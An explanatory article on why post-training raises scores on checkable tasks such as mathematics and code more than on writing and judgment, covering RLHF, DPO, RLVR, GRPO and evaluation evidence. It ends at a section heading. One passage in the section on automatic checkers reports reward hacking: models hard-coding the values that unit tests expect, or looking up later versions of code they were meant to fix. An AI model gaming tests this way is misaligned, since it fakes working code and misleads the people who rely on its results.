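# Uneven effects of post-training on verifiable and open-ended tasks

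## What post-training does and what makes a task checkable

Post-training is all the training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn a system that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. They train the model with example answers to imitate, judgments of which answers are better, and automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Post-training has raised scores in mathematics and programming, where software can mark an answer right or wrong, far more reliably than it has improved writing, advice or judgment. On those open-ended tasks, it often makes a model's answers more alike.

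Much of the unevenness starts with the signal that each stage of training supplies. Two requests show how these signals differ. One is to find the number of positive divisors of 360, which is 24. The other is to write a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. The story request comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models.

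### From base model to imitation

Pre-training, the first stage, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. It may answer the divisor question, or it may produce four more exercises, because pages with one such question often have several. It may follow the story request with a list of other writing prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this behavior to the training objective, since predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user wants.

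Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write them, and the SFT set held some 13,000 prompts. Current sets are much larger and mostly machine-written. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an SFT mix of about 2.3 million examples, with most answers coming from other developers' reasoning models. Each training update makes an example answer a little more probable by lowering −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x.

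For the divisor problem, the example is a worked solution: 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, so it has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. This solution can stand in for most other correct ones, since they all end at 24. The signal has the same form for the story, but a single bear story cannot represent the hundreds of others that would have served as well, and the loss does not reward any of them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which an unconstrained model with a single target answer per prompt minimises the loss by giving that answer probability one.

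### Learning from comparisons

Picking the better of two stories is easier than writing a good one, and preference tuning takes advantage of that. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; nine answers give 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the pairs, using a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer.

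The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Since only differences enter, adding 10 to the score of every bear story would change no prediction. The score therefore has no natural zero, and a 2 for a story says nothing about a 2 for a divisor solution.

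This stage provides the first signal about the story's quality, but the signal is imprecise. Labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a reward model also learns their biases, such as a preference for longer answers. The divisor problem is judged the same way. If one solution ends at 24 and another at 20, a labeller who works through them will choose the first, but a labeller in a hurry may choose whichever looks tidier, so the score reflects correctness only as far as labellers notice it.

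Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) next tunes the model to score well on the reward model. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that the model π produces. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as π moves away from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the text it was fitted on, and without the penalty π can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

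The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The tuned model is the reference model reweighted. Take two bear stories that the reference model would write equally often, one scoring 1 point higher. With β = 1 the tuned model writes the better-scoring story 2.7 times as often. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000, which is one route to narrowing, a fall in the variety of a model's answers. The formula also shows what reweighting cannot do. An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, and a very improbable one may never turn up in training at all. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" for this reason.

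Below, β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference and gives the reward less influence. Some papers use β for the inverse. Dierking and colleagues, for example, put β⁻¹ in front of the KL term and write the solution with exp(βr), so raising their β weakens the penalty. Even within one convention, a value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because the solution depends on r and β only through r/β.

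Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers instead approximate the solution by trial and error. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score higher than a second network, the value model, predicted. It also clips each update to keep changes to the model small.

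Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches for the same solution without the sampling. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss on the model itself:

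−log σ(β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)]),

with A the preferred answer and B the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of A relative to B, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. No separate reward model is needed. In a comparison in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an earlier open model family, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine and PPO about 28 hours on two, for similar average scores, though the team had not tuned its reward model.

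Preference pairs can be built without anyone judging which answer is better. For their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a sibling with 0.6 billion. On a development version, further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, so the contrast between the answers provided useful information that the preferred answers alone did not.

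### Marking by program

*Tulu 3* also introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). RLVR uses the objective above, including the penalty, but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The function gives 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. For school mathematics, it extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. For written constraints, such as a required format, it runs a small test specific to that constraint.

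Under such a reward, all correct solutions to the divisor problem get the same score. At the exact optimum, the solution formula therefore keeps their odds relative to one another the same as in the reference model, and only wrong answers become less likely. A reward model gives nearly every bear story a slightly different score, and each difference changes the stories' relative odds. Real training runs stop short of the optimum and may not follow this pattern, but the two kinds of reward still favor different changes to the model's outputs.

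Most RLVR now uses some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources. GRPO drops the value model and compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose the model answers the divisor problem eight times and gets 24, 18, 24, 20, 12, 24, 16 and 36. The three correct answers (24) score 1 and the other five score 0, so the mean is 0.375. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.625 for each correct answer and −0.375 for each wrong one. The original method then divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.48, which gives advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. A correct solution gets the same advantage whether the model guessed the answer or derived it soundly. Every token (a word or word fragment) in a solution receives that solution's advantage, so training makes the three correct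 solutions more probable and the other five less so.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. They also skip the division, because it inflates the advantages on questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. They drop the KL penalty too, and report that this did not destabilise training. With β at zero, the solution formula no longer applies, but the clipping of each update, the length of the run and the model's initial tendencies still limit drift.

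The bear story has no answer key, but GRPO can still process it because the method needs only a number for each answer. *DeepSeekMath* took its numbers from a learned reward model. For open-ended chat, *Olmo 3* uses a judge model, a language model that reads the answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. With eight stories, the judge returns eight scores, and the subtraction works the same way as it does for checked answers. Under the original division step, a set of stories scored 0.80 and 0.82 would produce advantages as large as a set of solutions scored 0 and 1. About 80% of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning set for the *Olmo 3* reasoning models come from mathematics, code and precise instructions, where a program checks the answers.

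Developers seldom run these stages once and in order. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process, in which developers collect new preference data and train new reward models as the product changes. For reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why*, teams often skip preference tuning and go straight from an instruction-tuned model to RLVR. Several 2026 pipelines split the work by subject. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on science and mathematics, then the training of twelve specialist models, and finally distillation of all twelve into a single student model. The Chinese company DeepSeek likewise uses SFT and GRPO to train separate experts for its V4 models, then merges them by distillation. This lets developers use a different reward for each subject, but they still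 have to find a reward for each one.

### Checkability as a matter of degree

How hard that is depends on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree, not just passed or failed. The last condition is easy to meet, because averaging pass-or-fail results over many attempts gives a graded score, such as three out of eight on the divisor problem. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly argues that a system can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

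Wei's "law" is better read as a rule of thumb, because no one has measured the two quantities Wei calls proportional. Its main support is that AI has solved most benchmarks that are easy to verify. But Wei observes that benchmarks failing the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The mechanism is more convincing than the benchmark record. A check that is accurate and easy to run allows many updates, each carrying a good deal of information.

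A task is also easier to check when someone has already done the slow work of writing an answer key or tests. A competition problem is quick to mark with a key, but without one, marking it may take as long as solving it. Running a good set of tests takes moments, while reading code for errors is tedious.

Wei's first condition concerns whether people agree on what a good solution is, and the others mostly concern how much effort checking takes and how accurate it is. Considering these separately helps to classify particular tasks.

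| Task | Would competent people agree on what is right? | What would it take to confirm? |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Yes, for behaviour the tests cover | Seconds of computing |
| Summary | On factual errors, yes; on emphasis and length, partly | A careful reading of the source |
| Medical advice | Often, given the full case | An expert's time, or months of follow-up |
| Research plan | Partly; several plans may be sound | Carrying out the research |
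| Poem | No | No procedure would settle it |

Code is highly checkable, but the check is only as good as the tests. Ettinger and colleagues had a language model write many of their tests, and kept a problem only if its model-written solution passed more than 80% of the tests. They tried two rewards, one based on the share of tests passed and one given only for passing every test.

Summarization falls between verifiable and open-ended tasks. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an early demonstration of RLHF, had no checker for a good summary, so it trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Whether a summary misreports its source is a matter of fact, but people are poor at catching these errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which human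 evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with unlimited time.

Medical questions range from exam questions with an answer key, which are as checkable as the divisor problem, to worried patients' questions, which are less so. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, divides the field into four task categories, including open-ended question answering, and chooses a reward for each based on the expected output and available feedback. Advice can also have a right answer but take too long to check for use in training. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Research plans are also slow to test, and several different plans may be equally worth carrying out.

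The poem and the diet are both hard to check, but for different reasons. Whether the diet improves health has a definite answer, and more money, better tools or a longer wait would help find it. OpenAI's researchers suggested giving evaluators tools for questions like this, which take long research to verify. No amount of research would show which bear story is correct, because many different answers deserve a high score and readers can disagree about them without anyone being mistaken.

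Such tasks make up much of what people ask for. In the InstructGPT prompt data, about 57% of requests were for open-ended generation and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering. But preference data don't distinguish errors from differences in taste. Suppose labellers split 60–40 over two pieces of medical advice because some of them misread the case, and 60–40 over two poems because their tastes differ. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns both pairs the same reward gap, about 0.41.

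## How uneven the gains are

People who complain that post-training has worked badly for writing, advice or judgment may mean that models improved more slowly at these tasks than at mathematics, that the average answer got worse, or that answers became more alike while their average quality did not fall. These outcomes can occur together, but each requires different evidence.

To show that models improve more slowly on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, an evaluator has to score a series of models on the same tasks of both kinds, without changing the marking. Testing one model once can't show a rate of improvement, however badly the model does. The gains are also hard to compare when they are measured in different units. Suppose accuracy on divisor problems goes from 60% to 90% while readers' average rating of bear stories goes from 6.0 to 6.4 out of 10. The first gain looks larger,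 but there is no standard way to convert accuracy points into rating points. A shared measure helps, such as how often each model matches a skilled person's work.

To test whether average writing quality has fallen, readers choose the better of two stories written for the same prompt, one by an earlier checkpoint and one by a later checkpoint, without knowing which is which. If they choose the later checkpoint's story clearly less than half the time, the writing has got worse. The decline can be attributed to post-training only if both checkpoints come from the same training run, because separately built models also differ in size and data.

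Narrowing is visible only across many answers to the same prompt. Suppose two checkpoints each write 100 bear stories, and both sets have an average rating of 6.4. The seal is a rival, a lifeguard or a liar in the earlier set, but in 80 of the later stories it is lonely and learns to trust the bear. The later stories are as good on average, so comparing one answer from each checkpoint would typically show no loss. The change matters to a teacher who wants thirty different stories, but not to someone who wants only one. Researchers have compared the variety of Olmo 3's answers at successive training stages for this reason. Narrowing doesn't affect accuracy scores either, since a model that now uses only one way of making 24 still gets full marks.

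### METR's time horizons and judgment tasks

Most of the evidence from late 2026 concerns slower improvement, and much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%. METR defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. A four-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, regardless of how long the model itself works.

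METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

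In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. The METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Yet the same summary reports that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal also reports both findings. They are compatible if the bar marks competent work and "useful" means work that METR would adopt, but neither account defines the bar. Either way, the best designs improved over the year.

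Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used what may be the same test on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, with a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. If the score depends on matching such ratings, a program can grade the task, but the answer key consists of people's opinions. A model that disagreed with the raters for good reasons would lose marks, just like one that misread the argument.

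It is hard to tell from this whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding, because coding was measured by a number, which grew tenfold in a year, and judgment by a verbal grade, which moved from one level to another. METR has few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that they "are much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

The gap is clearer within a single model. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, but limited this assessment to "verifiable tasks".

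### Tasks set by OpenAI's staff

METR's tasks were made for testing, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents on work that the company's own researchers gave them. (An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor.) Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on this work than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and more verifiable.

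The first two rows below show how often the agents finished without anyone stepping in, from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other two rows are rough estimates from an S-shaped logistic curve drawn through those rates, with the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
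| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of the OpenAI tasks that agents completed with 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's suite. Agents seem to have improved somewhat more slowly on messier work, but the comparison is uncertain because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed. Researchers may have learned what to delegate, in which case the agents improved less than the figures suggest.

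At 80% success, the implied length hardly moved. This row depends on extrapolating the curve far beyond the observed rates, but it resembles the result that Naam (2026) emphasizes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* converts general capability scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the success threshold. If the working week reported for METR's suite is a 50% horizon, the comparison is 40 hours against 2.2, a factor of about 18.

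Ratios between short horizons can also make a modest difference in ability look large. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A small gain in ability can therefore move a horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold step, to 5 hours, requires a much larger gain. If staff tasks behave like METR's, OpenAI's 80% horizon of about 15 minutes falls in the range where difficulty barely changes with task length.

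Errors in the human times are another possible source of the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would still leave a factor of about eight between the two 50% horizons. The doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. The errors may be larger in METR's new suite, though, where most of the human times are estimates.

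The gap is probably real, but the comparison changes several things at once. Staff tasks are harder as well as harder to check, and some may be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam also discusses. OpenAI's results also don't closely match how easy the tasks are to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. They failed most of these coding tasks even though tests can check inference code at least in part. The researchers OpenAI interviewed did, however, complain about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

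### The "growing chasm"

Ten days before METR's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made a stronger claim about the same gap. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* describes "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, they reject both the prediction that superintelligence will soon cure nearly everything and the reply that slow clinical trials rule this out. They would ask how to make drug testing faster. The chasm matters to their argument because many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research, and most tests of that ability use tasks with easily verified results.

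Their main evidence is an experiment in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team, which included Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, found two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write out the main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, to answer the same questions and write a paper. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

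The logs show that the agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterward. Their own automated reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. The agents also broke strict limits on paper length, so they failed at least one requirement that a program could have enforced.

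The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The team acknowledges both weaknesses and its own known position in the debate. The scaffold, the software around a model that organizes its work, may also have contributed to the failures, and a better one might fix some of them. Still, two rejections by people who had spent months on the same questions are good evidence that the agents fell well short.

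These results are much weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing that would require repeated tests with successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run. For now, the OpenAI figures weakly support their view, and METR's grades show that models have been catching up with the standard on at least one open-ended task, evaluation design.

### GPT-5.2's writing

The best-known example of an actual decline, as opposed to a smaller gain, comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At a town hall for software developers in January 2026, he took a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, as quoted by Wilkins in *Sam Altman Says Oops*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding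 and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth it sometimes neglects one thing while working on another.

Altman was comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5, so this looks like a fall in average quality from one product to a later one. Company heads seldom volunteer that a new product is worse at something, which makes the admission credible. But he didn't say how large the fall was, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 are not two checkpoints from one run. Some of what users noticed may have been narrowing. Wilkins cites a reviewer who found GPT-5.2's tone flatter, and a reader could get that impression from weaker sentences or from seeing the same sentences repeatedly.

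Altman hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A blind comparison of their stories and letters with GPT-4.5's on the same prompts would show whether the quality has recovered. Taking several samples per prompt would also show whether their writing is as varied as GPT-4.5's.

### Why open-ended work might lag

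The most obvious explanation for the uneven gains is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Other differences could also explain them. Open-ended tasks tend to be longer, and their results take longer to arrive. Developers may also spend less effort on these tasks, or evaluators may measure them badly.

Task length matters, but it apparently isn't the whole explanation. According to OpenAI, agents finished 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of the longer ones in October. But the time horizon is much shorter on staff tasks than on METR's suite, which suggests that models don't do equally well on checkable and open-ended tasks that take a person the same time. Models also still trail people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a short task, and the agents in the research experiment stopped with hours left.

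Slow feedback is a more plausible explanation. The abstract of Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* attributes limited progress in research planning and strategy to "weak or delayed verification". Scale AI has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells evaluations and training environments, but the mechanism is sound, since a training run can't wait a year for a result. However, delay can't explain the trouble with writing. Readers can compare two bear stories in a few minutes, but their feedback is weak because they disagree.

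Poor measurement could make open-ended progress look slower than it is. Suppose a new model writes the better story for 80% of prompts, and each judge identifies the better story 70% of the time. The new model then wins only 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of comparisons, so a large gain looks small. Random errors like these shrink a difference without reversing it, though a judge's consistent bias can reverse it. Random errors also can't easily explain why METR's staff found no useful design, or why experts rejected both papers.

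The way progress is measured can also make gains on checkable tasks look larger. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's original suite, like most AI benchmarks, used tasks that were well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much human work. Naam, like Wei, points to selection, since benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to mark. A rising score on such a benchmark shows real progress on tidy tasks, but is weaker evidence of progress on the rest of a programmer's job.

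The explanation hardest to separate from checkability is that gains depend on where developers direct their effort. Altman's account supports this directly, as does a comparison by the research group Epoch AI. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether four measures of progress had sped up since reasoning models appeared in 2024. Three had: a general capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. It showed no such acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its whole history best.

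WeirdML V2 did not accelerate with the others, even though it is checkable by a program that scores the submitted code on its accuracy. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits. The evidence is thin, with only about a year of data from before reasoning models, but it suggests that fast gains require a task to be checkable and to resemble what developers train on.

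Developers focus on mathematics and code partly because the answers are easy to check, so effort and checkability are not independent. If OpenAI had put as much effort into GPT-5.2's writing as into its coding, the writing would probably have improved, but nobody knows by how much. To find out, a developer could take two copies of one base model, train one on code and the other on writing with the same computing power and staff time, and have blind judges compare each model's work with that of skilled humans.

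## Training against an automatic checker

Mathematics and code attract so much training because software can check the answers, which lets a developer give a model more practice by adding computers. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner contrasts this with human marking, which limits a model to as many attempts as the developer can pay people to mark and requires scarcer experts as the problems get harder.

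A checker also gives the same answer the same mark every time, regardless of tone. A guest on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast contrasted this with human judges, who prefer longer answers. A wrong answer to the divisor problem scores zero, however long or confident it is.

Models may easily fool even a checker that is hard to flatter. The same guest described models that worked out which values a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of code) expected, then wrote those values straight into their code. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that build training tasks for them. The interviewees mentioned resistance to this kind of cheating more consistently than any other quality. One researcher warned that a model might look up later versions of the code it was supposed to fix. Barber and Denain also heard that many programs can pass the same tests although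 some are better designed. All of these programs get full marks, so training doesn't favor the better design.

An automatic check costs little to run, but training tasks are expensive and each attempt may give the model little information. Barber and Denain say a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each one. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, points out that a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information, whereas pre-training provides information with every token. A pass-or-fail mark provides at most one bit on average, and reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to about 0.14 bits at a 2% success rate and to zero at 0%. Several interviewees therefore wanted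 tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Scores also rise because mathematics benchmarks grade answers the same way the training does, so a model can gain marks just by learning to put its answer in the right place. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a small model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. RLVR raised the model's accuracy from 71.6% to 79.8%. Correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6% of all answers, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, so formatting accounts for only 1.2 of the 8.2 points gained.

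### Tasks that a model can repeat

A reliable check isn't enough if the model can't make thousands of attempts. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel finds that AIs have improved much more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary websites and programs) than at mathematics and coding. This is puzzling because it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return.

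Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all try the checkout page on Amazon, because Amazon will detect and block them. Karpathy's conditions for practising a task, which Willison (2025) quotes, are similar, but Patel uses the idea to explain why some checkable tasks lag behind others.

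| Task | Can software or a simple count mark the result? | Can a model restart it thousands of times? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in code with tests | Yes | Yes, on identical copies |
| Order an item from a live shop | Yes | No, the shop blocks the agents |
| Win an election | Yes, by counting votes | No |
| Write a bear story | No | Yes |

Developers can build copies of websites for models to practise on. Barber and Denain report that a simple replica costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good imitation of a complex product such as Slack. A lab researcher complained that many cheap copies were too buggy to use. These costs support Patel's account, but they don't show that repetition is the main obstacle. Patel also mentions that models see much less visual material in pre-training, and that an hour of video takes about a million tokens.

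Patel expects AI to become good enough at coding to build the copies itself, which would probably speed up progress on computer use. Nobody can build a faithful copy of an election or a new business, and the results of these may take years to arrive. For such tasks, Patel hopes models will learn from real work through on-policy self-distillation. This method trains a model to make the same predictions without the notes and experience of a long session as it makes with them. It needs no checker, but it can only pass on lessons the model drew correctly during the session.

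### Ability and reliability

A model's accuracy can rise because it solves problems it could not solve before, or because it more consistently solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers distinguish these cases using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.2 per attempt. With one attempt per problem, it solves 20 on average, so its pass@1 is 20%. The chance that 16 attempts at a problem all fail is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so its pass@16 is about 97%. Suppose that after tuning, the model solves 70 of the problems with probability 0.95 per attempt and never solves the other 30. Its pass@1 rises to 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%, but its pass@16 falls to about 70%, because more attempts don't help with the other 30.

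| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 69.8% |
| 4 | 59% | 70% |
| 6 | 74% | 70% |
| 16 | 97% | 70% |

Someone who will read only one answer should choose the tuned model. Someone with a proof checker, who can sample 16 proofs and keep any that passes, should choose the base model. (Pass@k ignores how the correct answers differ from one another, so it is only a rough guide to variety.)

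*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reports the same kind of crossover in real models. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, across several model families and training algorithms. The trained models did better at small k but worse at large k. They concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, but found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger teacher's answers, can add new ways of reasoning.

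Luck could explain some successes at large k. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a source of many benchmark problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of being right at least once. But Yue and colleagues also examined the reasoning, which is better evidence than the final answers alone, and found that the trained models' solutions were ones the base models could already produce.

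Even so, an ability that appears once in a million attempts is of little use. Suppose a problem takes two unusual steps, and the base model gets each right once in 1,000 tries. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost certainly never produce a correct answer to reward. But if the developer first trains the model on easier problems that need only one of the steps, until it gets each step right half the time, it will solve the hard problem in a quarter of attempts. Users would call this a new ability, even though the base model could have solved the problem in principle.

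Longer training runs could exploit this by moving to harder tasks as the model improves. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a direct reply to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A curriculum is a planned sequence of training tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe a similar practice. They want a smooth range of difficulty, and one said that tasks with a 0% success rate become learnable after some training on the others. This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because a task with no successes in 128 attempts may still have a true success rate of 0.1%.

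Yin and colleagues took 32 samples for each of 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Their base model solved 30 problems at least once, a version trained with a checker on mathematics solved 35, and a version trained with a checker on questions from many subjects solved 38. The many-subject version's lead over the base model grew from 4.4 percentage points at one attempt to 8.9 at 32, whereas in a crossover the lead would shrink and then reverse. On the 2026 exam alone, however, the base model solved 11 of the 30 problems and the mathematics version solved 9. These differences are small, and the base model might still overtake the trained versions at several hundred attempts.

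The evidence in 2026 therefore supports a narrower claim than either title suggests. RLVR clearly makes models more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do. Whether a long, well-ordered training run also adds ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets in the comparison. For agents, reliability may matter more than added ability. On a 20-step task where any mistake causes failure, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82%.

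### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

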